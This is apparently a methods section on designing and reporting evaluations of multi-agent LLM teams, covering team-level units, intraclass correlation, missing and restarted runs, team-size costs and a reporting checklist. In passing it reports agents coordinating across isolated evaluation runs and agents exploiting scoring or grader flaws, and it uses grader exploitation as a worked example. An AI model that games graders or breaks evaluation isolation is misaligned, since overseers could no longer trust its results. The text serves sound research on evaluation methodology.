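Suppose a laboratory compares four messaging teams with four silent ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. It then discovers that a messaging team and a silent team could read each other's files, so neither team's result belongs to a single condition. Excluding both teams leaves three against three and raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.10. If 60 supposedly separate agents in a no-interaction control shared a memory, the control has one unit instead of 60.

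Leaks between teams can bias a result in either direction. If silent teams pick up solutions from messaging teams, the difference between the conditions shrinks. If several messaging teams copy one solution, their similar scores lower the estimated variation between teams, and one team's luck looks like a reliable effect.

The music experiment had a similar risk because participants could talk to one another outside the website. Salganik and colleagues excluded anyone who had heard about a particular song or band from a friend, along with everything people did after logging off or after two hours. They could not rule out remaining leaks, but those would probably have made the worlds more alike, so the true differences between worlds were probably at least as large as those measured. A laboratory comparing two conditions cannot assume that its own leaks would also make it underestimate the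 difference.

Evaluators can test isolation by putting a different random string in each team's files and later searching the other teams' logs for it. The string needs to be random because agents with the same model can produce the same ordinary phrase without any contact, as the 18 identical branch names suggest. The search can miss leaks that do not include the string. Restarting the agents does not guarantee isolation either. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents coordinated with agents from other evaluation runs.

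### Missing, restarted and selected teams

Runs often fail for technical reasons, and excluding them can change the result. When Anthropic applied strict memory limits, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. Relaxing the limits cut this to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Excluding the crashed attempts would therefore have made the model look better. For example, if 50 of 100 attempts pass and 6 crash, the pass rate is 50% if crashes count as failures and 53% if they are excluded.

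Missing results matter more when there are few units. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a programming benchmark for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. Depending on the 23 missing results, the score on the full set could vary by at most 4.6 points. But if a laboratory starts four teams, one crashes, and the other three average 60%, the average for all four could be anywhere from 45% to 70%, depending on the missing score. Calculating these two extremes shows whether the conclusion depends on the missing team.

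Restarts are harder to notice because the final number of teams looks right. Suppose half of all teams succeed in either condition, but the laboratory restarts each unsuccessful messaging team once, believing that something went wrong. The reported success rate for messaging teams will then be 75%. Comparing the number of teams started with the number reported would expose this if the system logs every start automatically.

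Reporting only the best run has a similar effect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) collected 60,000 attempts by agents on a programming benchmark and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. A laboratory that reports the best of several runs for one condition and a single run for the other could get a difference of that size from chance alone.

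In the packing task, Park, Kontonis and colleagues reported the best run for both teams and single agents because they wanted to know whether either could beat the record. Their record score of 0.945 was the best of 20 three-hour team runs. When they added a fourth agent and gave teams of the same model up to 72 hours, the best score was 0.910, probably because there were only two runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of two is 0.6 above it. A reader who saw only the two best scores might conclude that the extra time and the fourth agent had made the teams worse.

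## Planning the study and writing up the result

A laboratory that can run 60 attempts per condition might divide them among three teams of 20 or twelve teams of five. If the ICC is 0.3, three teams of 20 give about 9 effective attempts and twelve teams of five give about 27. The twelve teams also leave more degrees of freedom. At pass rates near 50%, they would give the laboratory an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 40 percentage points between two conditions. With three teams of 20, the difference would have to be almost 90 points for the same chance of detection, so that plan could reliably detect only a change from almost total failure to almost total success.

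### The cheapest team size

Twelve teams usually cost more than three, even with the same number of agents. Each team needs its own server and files, and somebody has to read its logs. Let C be the cost of starting a team and c the cost of each agent, so that k teams of m agents cost k × (C + c × m). To compare team sizes fairly, multiply this cost by the variance of the overall average. The number of teams cancels, and the product is proportional to

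(C + c × m) × [ICC + (1 − ICC) / m]

Only two terms in this product change with team size. C × (1 − ICC) / m falls as teams grow, because more agents share the cost of starting the team. c × m × ICC rises, because the laboratory pays for agents whose results largely repeat their teammates' results. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

m = √[(C / c) × (1 − ICC) / ICC]

Suppose starting a team costs $40, each agent costs $4 and the ICC is 0.3. The best team size is √(10 × 0.7 / 0.3), or about five agents. Three teams of 20 would cost $360, and the same money buys six teams of five. The six teams make only 30 attempts, but these carry as much information as about 14 independent attempts, compared with about 9 for the 60 attempts from the larger teams. Six teams also leave more degrees of freedom than three, and the two gains together shrink the margin of error for a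 difference between two conditions by about a third.

The laboratory has to guess the ICC before it has any data. With the same costs, the best team size is 14 agents if the ICC is 0.05 and three if it is 0.5. A moderately wrong guess does little harm. If the true ICC is 0.3, teams of ten cost only 12% more than teams of five for the same precision, but teams of 20 cost 52% more.

Logs from a pilot run can improve the guess of the ICC. In one run by Wang and colleagues, nine agents searched for the source of a groundwater contamination. After one agent posted a new solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. A laboratory that saw this in a pilot and wanted to score each agent separately should plan for a very high ICC and spend its money on more teams.

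### When team size is part of the question

The formula bases team size only on cost, so its results can be absurd. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost of most of their agents at a flat $18.16 each for a 12-hour run, with no separate charge per team. If C is close to zero, the formula's optimal team size is one agent, and a study of single agents can't measure teamwork.

Size can also change what teams do. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, the average score was lower with 100 agents than with 64. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of two, four and eight on a ranking problem and gave some members expert information about it. Larger teams fell further behind their best-informed member, because the others tended to propose compromises instead of deferring to the expert. When Anthropic had between 10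 and 80 agents build a computer game together, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell as teams grew, steeply for two older models. A laboratory that studied only small teams to save money would have missed all three effects.

Team size sometimes matters less. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents talk freely for up to 1,000 rounds and found that their vocabulary kept growing while the range of meanings stayed narrow. They saw a similar levelling-off when a single model responded only to its own earlier output, and using five or ten agents did not reliably widen the range. A small team may be enough for that question, but the researchers could know this only because they had tried several sizes.

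A laboratory should choose the team size its claim is about, then run as many teams of that size as its budget allows. If the claim is about teams of 100 and the budget covers only two, the laboratory could run many teams of five and ten to estimate how results change with team size, then use the two large teams to check whether the trend continues. The write-up should report the two large-team results separately, because the trend among small teams may not hold at 100.

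### How six recent studies count their teams

Five of the six studies below have already come up. The sixth, *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gave each team a planner that reads the full requirements, an executor that edits the files and a verifier that approves or rejects the result.

| Study | Agents per team | Teams per condition | Unit behind the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* | About 610 over 30 simulated days | 30 | Run |
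| Kong and colleagues | 3 in most conditions | 3 per model | Run, or pair of runs |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 in the main comparison | 10 or 11 per task; 1 to 5 for teams of 16 to 100 | No intervals for scores; standard deviation across teams |
| Pappu and colleagues | 4 in the main comparison | 30 on ranking tasks; 100 problems per benchmark | Team on ranking tasks; no intervals for benchmarks |
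| Kim and colleagues | 3 | 90, one per task | Team |
| Anthropic, search for software vulnerabilities | 45 | One curve per model; number of runs not given | No intervals |

None of the six pools teammates to get an interval for its main result. In several, this mistake is almost impossible because the whole team produces one result, such as a majority vote or the best solution any member submitted. Pooling is more tempting when every agent has its own score, as in the clone experiment. Wang and colleagues do average over agents in a side analysis of how agents write on their forum, using up to 1,000 agents from 110 teams of one model and 320 from 39 teams of another. For a claim about new teams, the sample sizes would be 110 and 39.

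The forum simulation, which treats its 30 runs as the sample rather than their roughly 18,000 simulated users, is the best example for other researchers to follow. The simulated forum averaged 593 opening posts a month, with a 99% interval from 577 to 610. In 30 samples of one month each from Voat, the real forum it imitates, the average was 569, with an interval from 495 to 642. The study also reports that, at the 1% significance level, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least 0.91 standard deviations. It therefore treats overlapping intervals as rough agreement, not proof of a match.

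Kong and colleagues needed such a calculation more, because one of their main conclusions is negative. They tried 13 ways to widen the range of meanings, usually with three runs per model in each condition, and report that none worked reliably. With three runs against three, a permutation test on a single model could not have reached significance, however large the effect. Their regressions can reach lower p-values, but three runs still provide little evidence that an intervention does nothing. Some of their standard errors also treat pairs of runs as independent, although with three runs each run belongs to two of the three pairs, so one unusual run affects both. Their evidence that the range narrows is much stronger, because it comes from 15 long runs with five models.

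A missing interval does less harm if readers can calculate their own. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5 for ten teams on a machine-learning task, which gives a 95% interval of about 73 to 85. Readers can calculate much less from the results for the largest teams. The drop between 64 and 100 agents is based on two runs of each size on three tasks, and on two runs of one size and one of the other on the fourth. Even if size made no difference, the results on all four tasks would move in the same direction one time in eight.

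On the hardest benchmark in the study by Pappu and colleagues, teams answered 28% of 100 problems correctly and the best single model answered 29%. An interval for the teams' score alone runs from about 20% to 37%, so this result doesn't show which is better. For the ranking tasks they do give standard errors, which support most of their claim that teams do worse than their experts on every task. In 11 of 12 combinations of task and information, the 95% interval for the teams' extra error is entirely above zero. In the twelfth, the extra error was 17%, with an interval from about −19% to 54%.

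Kim and colleagues are unusually open about missing results, and their figures show how much missing runs can matter. In one comparison, teams whose agents had separate roles but shared a conversation history passed 48.0% of the time, against 40.5% for teams with separate histories. But the shared-history condition had lost 48 of its 150 runs because one model ran out of quota. When they counted the missing runs as failures, its pass rate fell to 32.7%, below that of the other condition, and they called the comparison inconclusive.

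The same study found that verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that an automatic grader rejected. That figure leaves out 942 of 2,025 runs, which had no verdict, and the rate falls to 22% if those runs count as failures to produce a verdict. The published interval for the 49%, from 46% to 53%, is also narrow for a claim about new tasks, because it assumes the verdicts are independent even though the 2,025 runs cover only 25 tasks, with 81 runs of each.

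Judging all six studies by the number of teams alone would be unfair, because the cost of a run varies so widely. Kim and colleagues paid $326 for those 2,025 runs, or about 16 cents each. At Wang and colleagues' rate, a team of 100 costs about $1,800, so 30 such teams would cost roughly $54,000 for a single task. On one task, a team of 100 also needed 140 high-end graphics processors at the same time for 12 hours. Small teams are easier to repeat, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model with three agents and 400 with four. High cost is a good reason to run only one or two teams, but a paper should still report the number of runs.

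### A reporting standard

Medical journals already have a checklist for trials that assign whole groups. It was published in 2004 as an extension to CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, and Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues updated it in 2012. According to the checklist, researchers should identify the design in the title, explain how the analysis allowed for the groups, and give the number of groups, their size and the ICC they assumed when planning. They should also account for lost groups as well as lost individuals, and report an ICC for every primary outcome.

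Most of that carries over to agent teams. The following list adds a few things that matter when there are very few teams or when agents may find ways around their isolation:

1. Name the independent unit before the first run, together with the team size, the number of teams and the main outcome. Kim and colleagues did much of this for their comparison of role rules, where they fixed a plan of 450 runs and three tests in advance.
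2. List every team's numerator and denominator, such as 18 of 20, 2 of 20 and 1 of 20.
3. Give the interval for the main result at team level and name the method. If the study has one team, say that no such interval exists.
4. State the smallest p-value that the design and test could produce. Without it, readers cannot tell whether p = 0.10 is a weak result or the strongest one possible.
5. Report the ICC with its interval, even if the interval is too wide to be useful on its own. Later studies can combine such estimates and plan with something better than a guess.
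6. Account for every team that started, including crashes, restarts and exclusions, and give the result with missing teams counted both as successes and as failures. Describe how the laboratory checked that teams could not reach one another, and what it found.
7. Match the claim to the number of teams, tasks and models. CONSORT likewise asks whether the findings apply to groups, to individuals or to both.

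If there is room for only one of these, it should be the second, because a reader who has every team's result can calculate the interval, the p-value and the ICC, and can see whether one team accounts for the whole effect.

Exclusions need particular care when communication is the treatment. Wang and colleagues dropped runs that ended because of infrastructure failures, scored runs without a valid submission as zero, and on two tasks excluded runs that used a known flaw in the scoring. Each rule is reasonable, but the last may remove more teams than single agents, because a team of ten has ten chances to find a flaw and a forum for sharing it. Readers need the number of exclusions in each condition to judge whether this happened.

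### A results paragraph, before and after

The study of the shared library, with its six teams of 20, could easily lead to a paragraph like this:

> Access to a shared solution library increased bug fixes 21-fold, from 1.7% to 35% of attempts (n = 120, p < 0.00001). Shared memory therefore makes AI agents much better programmers.

The percentages are correct, but the sample size and the p-value count agents instead of teams. Nothing tells the reader that one team supplied most of the successes, and the second sentence extends a result on one bug to programming in general. Here is a version that follows the list, assuming that the laboratory fixed its plan in advance and found no leaks:

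> Six teams of 20 agents, all running the same model, tried to fix the same bug. A random draw gave three teams a shared library of saved solutions. The analysis plan, dated before the first run, named the team as the independent unit. In the teams with the library, 18, 2 and 1 of the 20 agents fixed the bug, compared with 0, 1 and 0 in the teams without it. The average pass rates were 35% and 1.7%, a difference of 33 percentage points (95% interval −85 to 151, from Welch's t-test on team averages). An exact permutation test gave p = 0.20, and the lowest p-value possible with this design is 0.10. The intraclass correlation (ICC) among the library teams was 0.74 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.99). All six teams finished without a restart. To detect leaks between teams, each team's files contained a random string, which appeared in no other team's logs. One library team produced 18 of the 22 successes,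 so the library may help some teams a great deal, but the average effect remains very uncertain.

An abstract has no room for all of this, but it can still report the result accurately: "In one of three teams with a shared library, 18 of 20 agents fixed a bug that only 4 of the other 100 agents fixed." That sentence is as striking as the original, and it shows where the successes came from.

### Wording for one, three and ten teams

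Suppose a lab compares teams that can send messages with teams that cannot, and records whether at least half the agents on each team exploit a flaw in the grader. The table gives one possible result for each number of teams, along with wording that the result supports and wording that overstates it.

| Teams per condition | Teams that exploited the flaw | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
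|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 with messages, 0 of 1 without | "Most agents in one messaging team exploited the grader. This can happen in our setup, but one team cannot show how often it happens or whether messaging caused it." | "Messaging makes agents cheat." |
| 3 | 3 of 3 with messages, 0 of 3 without | "All three messaging teams exploited the grader and no silent team did. The result suggests an effect of messaging, but p = 0.10, the lowest value this design allows. The long-run share of messaging teams that do this could be as low as 29%." | "Teams that can send messages almost always exploit the grader." |
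| 10 | 7 of 10 with messages, 1 of 10 without | "On this task and with this model, messaging increased the number of teams that exploited the grader (7 of 10 against 1 of 10, p = 0.02). The 95% interval for messaging teams runs from 35% to 93%." | "AI agents cheat more when they communicate." |

The causal wording in the last row also requires that the laboratory assigned messaging at random and kept the teams apart. If the teams chose whether to use messages, "increased" should become "was associated with", regardless of the number of teams.
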